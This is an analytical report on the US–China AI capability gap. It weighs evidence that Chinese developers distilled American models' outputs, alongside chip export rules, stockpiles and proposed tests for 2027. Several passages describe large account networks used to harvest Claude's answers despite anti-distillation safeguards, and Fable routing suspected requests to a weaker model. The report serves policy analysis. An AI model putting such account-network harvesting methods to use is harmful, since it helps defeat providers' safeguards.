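The evidence that depends least on American companies comes from Chinese documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, job advertisements and official records. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers, translating them with GPT-4o mini and using 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described training smaller Qwen models on material from GPT-4 and GPT-4o in languages other than Chinese. Another team, from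 Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan, used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents.

The documents prove that Chinese researchers openly train on American outputs. They are weaker evidence about the capability gap, because these named cases involve research projects and smaller models rather than the flagship models that determine the gap. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to teams with little compute because they pay once for an expensive answer and can reuse it many times.

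American agencies make a much stronger claim. In a September 2026 advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. The advisory lists the American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee found in a joint November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

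These statements are not independent. The House investigation drew on the September advisory and consulted American developers, who presumably supplied evidence to the agencies too. Lists of accounts and targeted models can show that the companies collected outputs on a large scale, but to show that distillation is the "core" of their strategy, the agencies would need to compare its contribution with that of the companies' own research.

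A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The second claim has some support. Thinking Machines trained partly on Kimi K2.5's outputs, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor has acknowledged basing a leading product on K2.5, according to Fortune (2026). But using a weaker model to save money does not help an American company stay ahead, so these cases have little bearing on the length of the gap.

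### Why Kimi K3 sometimes calls itself Claude

When users ask K3 what it is, they often get the answer that it is Anthropic's Claude. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire cites this and similarities to Claude Fable's language as signs of distillation. The blogger ignacyr (2026) puts the rate at 15% in *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, but doesn't say who measured it or how.

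Ordinary web text could produce the same mistake, because a developer can absorb a rival's outputs from it without opening an account with that rival. People post conversations with Claude online, and Anthropic's coding tool by default names Claude as co-author of the changes it saves, so the name is common in public code repositories. In supplementary material to its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek denied deliberately training its base model on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that its web data contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

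Suppose K3's mistake about its own name had a probability of 0.5 if Moonshot trained on answers collected from Claude and 0.2 if it used only web text. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 2.5, which would raise the probability of direct copying from 50% to 71%. Moonshot could have trained K3 to give its correct name, so the absence of this mistake in a model doesn't rule out direct copying.

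Writing style is better evidence because it is harder to correct. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models and asked leading models which company's model wrote each text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but accuracy was at most 35% for the other eight developers. The leading models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's and the writing of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 models for GPT's, although they could recognise earlier Kimi models.

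Kimi and Qwen resemble different American models, which suggests that Moonshot and Alibaba used different outputs. If the resemblance came only from web text, both should resemble the same model, because the two companies can collect the same web pages. But style doesn't show how much a company copied. Desai and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report that names Alibaba as the largest source of exchanges with Claude, yet Qwen's writing looks like GPT's. Alibaba may have used Claude for code and GPT for prose.

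Tool-use habits are harder still to pick up from web pages. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compared how models carry out customer-service tasks. Of the models from outside Anthropic, Kimi K2 Thinking was the most similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both tended to verify a customer's email address when the task didn't require it. On tasks that both models in a pair completed correctly, the similarity in tool choice was 0.661 between Kimi and Claude but 0.196 between GPT-5 and Claude. The pattern also held when both models failed. Because the email check is unnecessary, two developers are unlikely to have arrived at it just by training their models to succeed.

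Such tests are better at confirming distillation than at ruling it out, because a developer can remove telltale phrases by telling the model to answer in a different format. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that one such phrase, "Let's solve this step by step", appeared in a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to a set of 200 problems.

Together, the February accusations, the writing style and the tool habits make it likely that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs at some point, but they don't show that K3 learned from Claude Fable 5 specifically.

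### The dates of Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's top technology official, wrote that Moonshot had "distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", as Chiacu reported for Reuters. He published no proof. Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two models' releases were too few to train a state-of-the-art model.

Outsiders had access to Fable 5 for only about half of those 37 days. Anthropic launched it on 9 June (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) and disabled it late on 12 June, after the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using it (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Global access was back by 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after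 a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Length | Public access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | About 4 days | Yes |
| 13 to 30 June | 18 days | No |
| 1 to 15 July | 15 days | Yes |
| 16 July | | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |

Moonshot's reply is convincing for pretraining. At the rate DeepSeek achieved on H800 chips, K3's estimated 1.0 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken 10,000 chips 34 to 106 days. Moonshot had newer chips, but it would still have needed time for the work after pretraining, so it must have designed K3 and done most or all of the pretraining before Fable 5 came out.

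The reply is much weaker for later training. Collecting 4 billion tokens would take about 520,000 exchanges at MiniMax's average length. Over the four days in June, that is 130,000 a day, or six or seven for each account in a network of 20,000, the size of one that Anthropic had found. At the $50 per million output tokens that Fortune gives for Fable, the answers would have cost about $200,000. Training K3 on them once takes

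6 × 104 billion × 4 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

which is about two hours' work for 1,000 H800s. Neither the price nor the time would have stopped Moonshot.

The order of K3's training makes it harder. Third-party notes on K3's technical report list fine-tuning on worked answers first, then RL on nine versions of the model, then training that combined them. If Moonshot used answers from June in the first stage, it had at most 34 days for the other two. The earlier central estimate for K3's RL was 180 to 1,800 chips for a month, so this was possible but tight. Moonshot would also have had to delay fine-tuning to wait for a model whose release date it didn't control. Answers collected in July would have left barely two weeks. They could have been more useful late in RL, for example if Fable graded K3's attempts or supplied new tasks.

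Fable's safeguards were a further obstacle. When a request looked like distillation, Fable passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so some of what Moonshot collected through Fable may have been Opus's work. Moonshot might have obtained outputs from Fable's predecessor, Mythos Preview, before June, but Anthropic had strictly limited access to that model, as *Behold Mythos!* describes.

Older Claude models are a more plausible source. Moonshot had collected millions of exchanges by February. The Anthropic report that Desai and colleagues cite describes another Moonshot campaign, which ran from May to July and began before Fable 5 existed. Claude models resemble one another, so K3's Claude-like language cannot show that Fable was the source unless it includes habits that only Fable has.

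The dates are therefore consistent with Kratsios's statement if "for the development" means that Moonshot used some Fable outputs in the final weeks, but they make it very unlikely that Fable gave K3 most of its ability. Lambert similarly judges from K3's quality that distillation from American models contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". That is an expert's impression rather than a measurement. It also covers all American models, and the Fable dates provide little evidence about the others.

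K3's win over Fable 5 on the Arena's web-page leaderboard is weaker evidence against distillation than it looks. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. But Lambert notes that a distilled model can outperform the one it learned from. Moonshot also did its own RL, so K3 could have learned from Claude's answers and still become better at one kind of task.

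Anthropic could settle the Fable question because K3's weights are public. It holds the exchanges that it attributes to Moonshot and could measure how predictable K3 finds Fable's exact answers:

d = average log probability of the collected answers − average log probability of comparison answers

The averages are per token. The comparison answers should come from the same version of Fable, in response to similar requests made after 27 July. Moonshot published K3's weights that day, so K3 cannot have trained on later answers. If d is clearly above zero, K3 probably trained on the collected answers. A value near zero would be evidence against this, though Moonshot could still have used Fable to grade attempts, which would leave no answers for K3 to memorise.

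### How much compute distillation saves

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's worked answers. Epoch AI collected these models' results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH and GPQA Diamond (science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
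| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Smaller models keep much less of R1's ability, and how much they lose depends on the test. The smallest still solves most MATH problems but scores only nine points above guessing on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test. A developer that wants to copy a frontier model's broad abilities therefore needs a large model of its own and has to pay for the pretraining.

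DeepSeek's report on R1 also shows that, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, distillation from a stronger model worked much better than RL alone. The distilled version scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, while the version DeepSeek trained with RL alone scored 47.0% and 55.0%.

Converting such gains into compute gives very different answers. Epoch AI finds that distillation from R1 saved several-fold pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond but a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. A developer cares about broad ability, for which the evidence is thinner:

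- Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper bound.
- OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on tests that require a lot of knowledge.

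Epoch AI bases its weak guess that the saving is several-fold but below tenfold on such cases. With the invented slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and 14 points of progress a year, a threefold saving equals about four months of progress and a sixfold saving nearly seven. K3 trailed by about five months at launch. If distillation cut the compute Moonshot needed by a factor of three, K3 would have trailed by about nine months without it.

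That is probably too much for K3. Qwen learned from R1's complete reasoning, which DeepSeek published, whereas American companies hide most of theirs. This would explain why DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to make Claude write its reasoning out. Distilled models also tend to do better on the benchmarks their developers had in mind than on other tasks, so some of the saving may disappear on private tests. Developers also still need large-scale RL to make agents reliable, and that requires task environments as well as answers.

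### Catching up with a model the public could not use

If distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close to American ones, they should take longer to match an American model the public cannot query. Mythos Preview provides a test. Anthropic gave it only to selected partners from April 2026, and Fable 5, the public version of its successor, passed on advanced cyber requests instead of answering them. Zhipu could therefore have learned very little about cyberattacks directly from these models.

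Zhipu still caught up on one important skill within about five months. According to the House committees' report, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That roughly matches K3's overall lag, although K3 was far behind on cyberattacks in July. The committees cite this finding to warn that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind, but it also counts against their view that much of China's progress rests on extracted capabilities.

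Zhipu might have obtained some of Mythos Preview's outputs through one of Anthropic's partners, or learned general programming from other American models and built its cyber skills on that. One skill at one company is also too little evidence to establish a typical delay. Even so, the case fits poorly with an American official's view, quoted by Reuters, that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

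## The restrictions of November 2026 and the running down of chip stocks

Chinese and American developers differ in so many ways that comparing their models rarely isolates one cause. A natural experiment can isolate a cause better, because an outside event changes one input for some developers on a known date, and an analyst can compare those developers before and after it.

In the autumn of 2026, the US government restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on methods that Chinese companies have long relied on. If either method was keeping the capability gap short, the gap should now grow.

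### The rule of 19 November

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, released the rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips.

The main provision controls shipments of chips rather than rental itself (see the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Worldwide, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. A second provision requires a licence for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

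"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and so scores 15,832, which puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. At the rate DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3, that many chips would take between 15 months and almost four years to complete a pretraining run the size of Kimi K3's. The rule therefore covers any foreign cluster on which a Chinese developer could train a leading model. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.

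Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". An operator that doesn't need more American chips might therefore keep its Chinese customers, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes disputable claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

Nvidia had begun to restrict supply before the rule. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 7 November that the company was telling cloud customers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. By 1 December it had temporarily suspended shipments to partners in Southeast Asia, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot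 deliver servers already on order. The supply of new chips for Chinese tenants therefore shrank from early November, but installed chips may keep serving them into February or later. It would be wrong to date both the fall in new supply and the loss of access to installed chips from 19 November.

### Safeguards without a starting date

The safeguards against distillation are harder to date because OpenAI and Anthropic introduced them gradually and say little about how they work. In February 2026 Anthropic described programs that search its traffic for patterns typical of distillation, stricter checks on new accounts, and the sharing of warning signs with other AI companies. It was also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. By June, Claude Fable 5 was passing suspicious requests to a weaker model.

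A safeguard also affects each Chinese developer differently. One that relies on a large network of resellers may lose most of its access in a week, while another may already have stored all the answers it needs. The best measure of the restriction would be how many answers each developer still obtained each month, which only the American companies can estimate.

### GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's forecast

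Reuters reported on 26 November, in a story carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), that the two restrictions were slowing Zhipu and could slow Moonshot. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The same person said that Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new chip rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

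This is one anonymous person's explanation for a delay that had lasted less than a month. The model also has about 3 trillion parameters, compared with 750 billion for Zhipu's current one, and large projects often run late. To illustrate with invented figures, such a delay might have a probability of 0.6 if Zhipu relied heavily on distillation and 0.4 if it did not. The delay would then raise the probability of heavy reliance only from 50% to 60%.

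On 23 November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models with two to three trillion parameters thanks to a new design. If that is right, Zhipu has so far lost little capability because of the delay to GLM-5.5. An independent score for GLM-5.4 would therefore be more informative than GLM-5.5's release date.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas compute entirely. The six-month interval matches the releases of K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The longer interval is a forecast, also from anonymous sources, and Moonshot would have a reason to make it pessimistic if it wanted more chips from Beijing or patience from investors.

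The forecast does say something about how much Moonshot relies on foreign chips. If the work behind a release stays the same and its duration depends only on compute, then

new interval = old interval ÷ (1 − share of compute lost)

An increase from six months to 12 implies that half of Moonshot's compute is abroad, about twice the average for China. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented foreign compute makes up 23% of China's total in 2026. Losing 23% would lengthen a six-month interval to only 7.8 months. Either Moonshot rents a far larger share of its compute abroad than the average Chinese developer, or the forecast also allows for a larger next model.

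A developer that loses half its compute can release a model of the planned quality late or a weaker one on time, so a longer interval doesn't necessarily mean an equally longer capability gap. With the invented slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the on-time model would score about three points lower. An analyst should compare the best score each developer has reached by fixed dates, which captures both delays and weaker models.

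### Chips that keep working and memory that runs out

A stockpile delays the effect of a ban, and the length of the delay depends on what the company has stored. A chip bought before a ban keeps working for years, so its owner can maintain its past performance but falls behind rivals that keep adding chips. If American developers doubled their compute every year and a Chinese developer's stayed constant, the Chinese developer would fall about three points further behind each year on the same slope. The gap would grow by two and a half months in the first year, with no sudden drop in performance on the date of the ban.

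Memory works differently because a chipmaker uses it up. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers have since relied partly on what they bought earlier. Once the stored memory is gone, output falls to what new supplies allow:

years until the stock runs out = stored stacks ÷ (stacks used per year − new stacks per year)

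The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had stored 13 million memory stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each. It expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about two million stacks in 2026. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make 600,000 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million processor dies across its Ascend range. Each 910C contains two dies and so needs four stacks per die. At that ratio, the full plan would use 6.4 million stacks a year. If CXMT supplied two million of those each year, Huawei's stock would cover the rest for about three years. It would run out at the end of 2027 if Huawei drew on it at that rate from the start of 2025.

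That date could be wrong by a wide margin, because the figures for 2026 are plans made in 2025 and Huawei has said its newer 950 series uses memory of its own design. The calculation mainly shows that a memory shortage would affect chip output at a different time from the loss of rented chips. The November rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to produce advanced chips for Chinese designers.

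Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. Garcia Herrero estimates that the Ascend 950DT and a competing chip from Cambricon are 55% to 75% less powerful than an H100, so replacing 100,000 rented H100s would take 220,000 to 400,000 of them. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC would have to make them, and its limited capacity also serves phone and car makers.

Smuggling is the least certain part of the supply. Nanos and colleagues infer its size from trade statistics, in which the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Ordinary servers take this route too, but shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per server, which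 suggests that many contain AI chips.

Nanos and colleagues put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026. If all $11 billion were eight-chip servers at $400,000 each, that would be 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips. The true number of chips could be lower because the total includes other servers, or higher because trade statistics miss some routes.

| Source of compute | Estimate | Expected course after November 2026 |
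|---|---|---|
| Restricted Nvidia chips already in China | Over 1.5 gigawatts, or nearly 600,000 B300-equivalents | Keep working, but make up a shrinking share of world compute |
| Smuggled servers | At least $11 billion in 2026 | New supply falls if enforcement works |
| Chips rented abroad | 23% of China's compute in 2026 | Fall from about February 2027 as operators seek licences or drop tenants |
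| Huawei's chips | Plan for 600,000 of the 910C in 2026 | Output grows until memory or factory capacity limits it |

Losing all the rented compute would set the average Chinese developer back by only about one point, or one month of progress. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States would have 12 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of six times, if Washington ended unregulated rental, smuggling and sales of Nvidia's H200. This wider crackdown would halve China's relative compute and set its developers back by about three points.

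Popular estimates are higher. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, imagines the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. A chip shortage alone wouldn't increase the lead that much within a year at this slope, unless it damages research more than the slope implies, but the loss of distillation could account for the rest. Losing a threefold saving in compute, which is probably more than distillation gave K3, would subtract over four times as many points as losing the average share of rented chips, whatever the slope.

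### H200 deliveries since August

Chinese companies have been receiving Nvidia's H200 under American licences since August 2026, which also allows a test of the effect of increased chip supply. The H200 has the same processing rate as the H100 but more and faster memory. A delivery of 90,000 H200s would roughly double the compute that Pilz and Khan project for DeepSeek.

If a chip shortage is the main cause of the gap, developers that received many H200s should improve relative to those that received few. A cluster delivered in August could have been ready in the autumn, and three months of pretraining followed by RL would lead to a release in early 2027. Doubling a developer's compute should add about three points. Under the talent explanation, developers that received many H200s should gain little.

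If the capital explanation is right, buyers should leave much of the licensed quantity unbought. Weak sales would be ambiguous evidence for it, because Beijing has discouraged purchases from Nvidia before. Strong sales would be clearer evidence that buyers had both the money and a need for chips.

The rental rule complicates this test because the same companies may gain chips at home and lose them abroad. Suppose a hypothetical developer has 100,000 H100-equivalents, 40,000 of them in Malaysia. If it loses those and receives 30,000 H200s, its compute falls by 10%, which would change its score by only half a point. An analyst who knew only about the H200s would expect the score to rise, and one who knew only about Malaysia would expect it to fall, so both would wrongly treat the flat result as evidence that chips don't matter.

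How developers use the H200s matters too. Moonshot, for example, could use new chips to serve waiting customers and keep its training runs the same size. That would make its service faster without improving its next model.

### Rental prices abroad and server prices in Shenzhen

If Chinese companies were renting a large share of the advanced chips in Asia, losing them as customers should leave data centers there with unused capacity and push rents down. This should happen well before any effect appears in AI models.

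The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 fell 7%, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to an index from the start-up Liquid Compute cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). Ronit Jain, the company's chief executive, said Asian operators with Chinese customers had excess capacity and were trying to sell it to American buyers. Liquid Compute is building an exchange for such sales, so it benefits from attention to the surplus.

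The timing weakens the case that the rule caused the fall. The Business Times reports that prices fell during October, before the rule and before the reports of Nvidia's 51% requirement. By contrast, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) describes the price as rising steadily until that month. Operators may have acted on rumours, or the market may have been cooling anyway. The price was still 58% higher than a year earlier, and new B300 orders took 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, so chips were not plentiful.

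A better test would compare rents for the same chip in Asia and America. If the rule removed Chinese demand, Asian rents should fall relative to American ones. The difference may not last, because American customers can use Asian data centers and would gradually take up the cheap capacity.

Prices in China rose much further above American prices. Stan reports that a B300 server cost up to $3.4 million on the grey market in Shenzhen, and Udinmwen had earlier reported a markup of $2.8 million. If both figures refer to the same kind of server, the ordinary price is about $600,000 and the Shenzhen price is more than five times as high. In July 2025 the premium on B200 servers was only about 50%.

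These prices are some of the strongest evidence for a shortage of chips rather than money, since they can persist only if someone is willing to pay them. At 5.7 times the ordinary price, a budget buys 18% as many chips. On the usual slope, a developer would lose 7.5 points as a result, more than K3's deficit at launch. But $3.4 million was the top of the range, perhaps for small orders during a panic, and large developers may have paid less.

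### Separating the effects of the two restrictions

If all Chinese models fall behind in 2027, the loss of rented chips and the loss of outputs from American models will both be possible causes. Comparing developers that depended mainly on rented chips with those that depended mainly on American outputs can distinguish the two.

ByteDance depended heavily on foreign data centers. Garcia Herrero reports that ByteDance is the main Chinese connection of Bridge and DayOne, the two largest China-linked operators in Southeast Asia, and that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a ByteDance loan reportedly meant for data centers there. Jain names Tencent as another customer of Asian operators. Neither ByteDance nor Tencent was among the companies that Anthropic accused in February of distilling Claude.

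MiniMax is the clearest candidate for the opposite group, since Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to it than to Moonshot or DeepSeek. DeepSeek had the fewest of the three and could serve as a comparison if most of its chips are in China. Moonshot seems to have depended on both foreign chips and the outputs of American models, and Zhipu may have too. These assignments are provisional because the location of each company's chips is mostly secret and Anthropic could count only the exchanges it detected.

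The method is called difference-in-differences. An analyst measures how far each group trails the American frontier before and after the restrictions, then subtracts the change in a comparison group that neither restriction affected much:

effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Subtracting the comparison group's change removes anything that affected all Chinese developers equally, such as a sudden American advance. In this example, all the scores are invented:

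| Group | Points behind the frontier, late 2026 | Points behind, late 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little exposure to either restriction | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| Mostly rented foreign chips | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mostly American outputs | 7 | 9 | +2 |
| Both | 6 | 12 | +6 |

The rental rule's effect is 4 − 1, or three points, and the safeguards' effect is 2 − 1, or one point. If the effects added up, developers exposed to both would have fallen five points, including the one point that affected everyone. They fell six, and the extra point would suggest that developers had been using each method to make up for a lack of the other, as expected if distillation saves compute.

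An analysis of only the last group would have shown that the restrictions worked together but not which had the larger effect, and an analysis of only the second group would have attributed four points to the rule instead of three.

The calculation assumes that the groups would have followed the same trend without the restrictions. An analyst can partly check this by comparing their scores in 2025 and early 2026. A richer company might still recover faster in 2027, so ByteDance and a start-up could diverge for reasons unrelated to the restrictions.

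The spread of methods inside China creates the opposite problem. If DeepSeek, in the comparison group, publishes a method that MiniMax, in the exposed group, then uses, the groups' scores stay close together and the calculation understates the effect. Comparing how long developers take to finish similar training runs would reduce this bias, because publishing a method doesn't give other developers more chips.

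The largest difficulty is the small number of developers. Suppose the change in one developer's measured deficit has a standard error of three points when it is based on one model at each date. With two developers per group, the difference between two groups also has a standard error of three points, which is as large as the effect in the example. Using four models from each developer in each period would halve the error if the models' errors were independent, but they probably aren't, because models from one developer often share a design.

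A more precise analysis would use the share of compute each developer lost instead of sorting developers into groups. If one developer lost 50% of its compute, another 20% and a third none, the compute-constraint explanation implies that the first should fall behind the most and the third the least. Knowing these shares would also let the analyst count H200 deliveries as a gain in compute.

### Predictions for 2027

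The rule's main effect on new models should begin in the summer. Most developers will have finished pretraining any model due in January or February before their foreign data centers reach the February deadline. A K3-sized run that began in March could take one to three and a half months on 10,000 H800s, followed by RL. The safeguards could affect models earlier because developers use collected answers in the later stages of training.

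This difference makes scaling01's forecast more useful. It predicts that a Chinese model will score 161 on Epoch's index around 7 March 2027. If American outputs had been giving Chinese developers a threefold saving in compute, and the safeguards ended that saving by November, a Chinese model should reach 161 about four months late, in early July. Reaching it in March would count against this version of the distillation explanation, but not against the compute-constraint explanation, because the models would have been trained mostly with chips that developers still had.

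A later score would be a better test of the compute-constraint explanation. If the best Chinese score rises from 161 at the American rate of 14 points a year, it should reach 168 in early September. The three-point loss in Rhodium Group's 12-to-one scenario would delay that to late November.

| Explanation | Prediction for 2027 | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute constraint | Models from July onwards fall behind most at developers that lost the largest share of their compute. A score of 168 arrives in late November instead of early September. | Developers that lost half their compute keep pace with those that lost none through December |
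| Talent | By December, losses show no lasting relation to lost chips or outputs. Changes follow the movement of researchers. | Heavily exposed developers fall behind while their research teams stay intact |
| Capital | By September, richer companies replace their rented chips at higher prices and start-ups fall behind. | Cash-rich companies still have unspent chip budgets in September |
| Diffusion | Chinese developers match major new American methods within six months throughout the year, even without access to the models. | They take much longer than in 2025 although American developers publish as much as before |
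| Distillation | A score of 161 arrives in July instead of March. Developers that collected the most answers lose the most. | The score arrives in March even though the American companies confirm that they cut off most collection |

The predicted order of the developers is more reliable than the predicted delays in months, which depend on the invented slope and on guesses about distillation. Under the compute-constraint explanation, the share of its compute that each developer lost should be enough to guess which would lose the most ground.

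Moonshot's next release would come in January 2027 at its usual interval, and in July or later at the longer one. A January release would be weak evidence of the rule's effect, since Moonshot would have done most of the training before the February deadline. The release after that would be a better test, provided Moonshot has lost its foreign compute by then.

### What could spoil the test

Larger models take longer to train even if a lab's chip stock doesn't shrink. GLM-5.5 has four times as many parameters as GLM-5.4. If its active parameters grew in proportion and Zhipu used the same number of tokens, pretraining would take four times as long on the same cluster. Moonshot's K4 is also supposed to be much larger than K3, and a final run with twice the compute would take twice as long. A long interval between models is evidence of a chip shortage only if it is still long after adjusting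 for the compute used to train the new model.

Washington could also change the rule before it has much effect. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and the US–China trade truce ends on 10 January. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond to unilateral action. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between strict enforcement and a deal with Beijing. In its scenario for a deal, Chinese companies would rent American compute through the big American cloud companies, and the United States would have three to five times as much compute as Chinese firms by 2030. In its strict enforcement scenario, the United States would have five to 17 times as much, depending mainly on China's own chip output.

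Even without a deal, some compute may stay available. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Others may stay with operators that don't need new American chips, or divide their work among unconnected sites below the threshold. If Chinese models then keep pace, that could be because the rule removed few chips. Interpreting any result therefore requires an estimate of how much compute each developer lost.

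Enforcement against smuggling tightened at almost the same time. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted the Singapore-based company Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities. If a developer lost both rented and smuggled chips, the effect of the rental rule could look larger than it was. This hardly matters for testing the compute-constraint explanation, because both changes reduce compute.

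The American frontier might slow down too. Rhodium Group notes that some supporters of strict chip controls also want to limit the speed of American development. If such limits took effect in 2027, the capability gap could shrink even while the restrictions were holding Chinese developers back. Comparing Chinese developers that are more and less exposed to the restrictions would still show their effect, because a slower American frontier would change every developer's gap by the same amount.

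## Which of the data can be obtained, and from whom

Someone already has most of the data these tests lack. Moonshot knows how many tokens Kimi K3 processed during RL, cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents, and Anthropic has the exchanges it attributes to Chinese developers. The table sorts the most useful data by how hard they are for an outsider to get.

| Availability | Data | Who has them |
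|---|---|---|
| Public now | Sizes, weights, scores, prices and speeds of open models | Everyone |
| Public now | Research compute spending of Zhipu and MiniMax | Everyone, through their Hong Kong filings |
| Obtainable with effort | The type of chip behind an open model, and its resemblance to American models | Anyone with the weights and some compute |
| Obtainable with effort | Single rental contracts and the locations of large data centers | Journalists and satellite analysts |
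| Held by a party that could be required to disclose | Total training compute of the largest models | Developers, and the EU's AI Office if it asks |
| Held by a party that could be required to disclose | Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad | Cloud companies |
| Held by a party that could be required to disclose | Chips ordered and delivered under US licences | Nvidia and the US Commerce Department |
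| Held by a party that could be required to disclose | Suspected distillation, by developer and month | American developers |
| Probably unobtainable | Smuggled chips held by each developer | Dealers and the developers |
| Probably unobtainable | RL tokens, the origin of training data, and how unlisted companies divide their compute | The developers |

### Published models and tests on them

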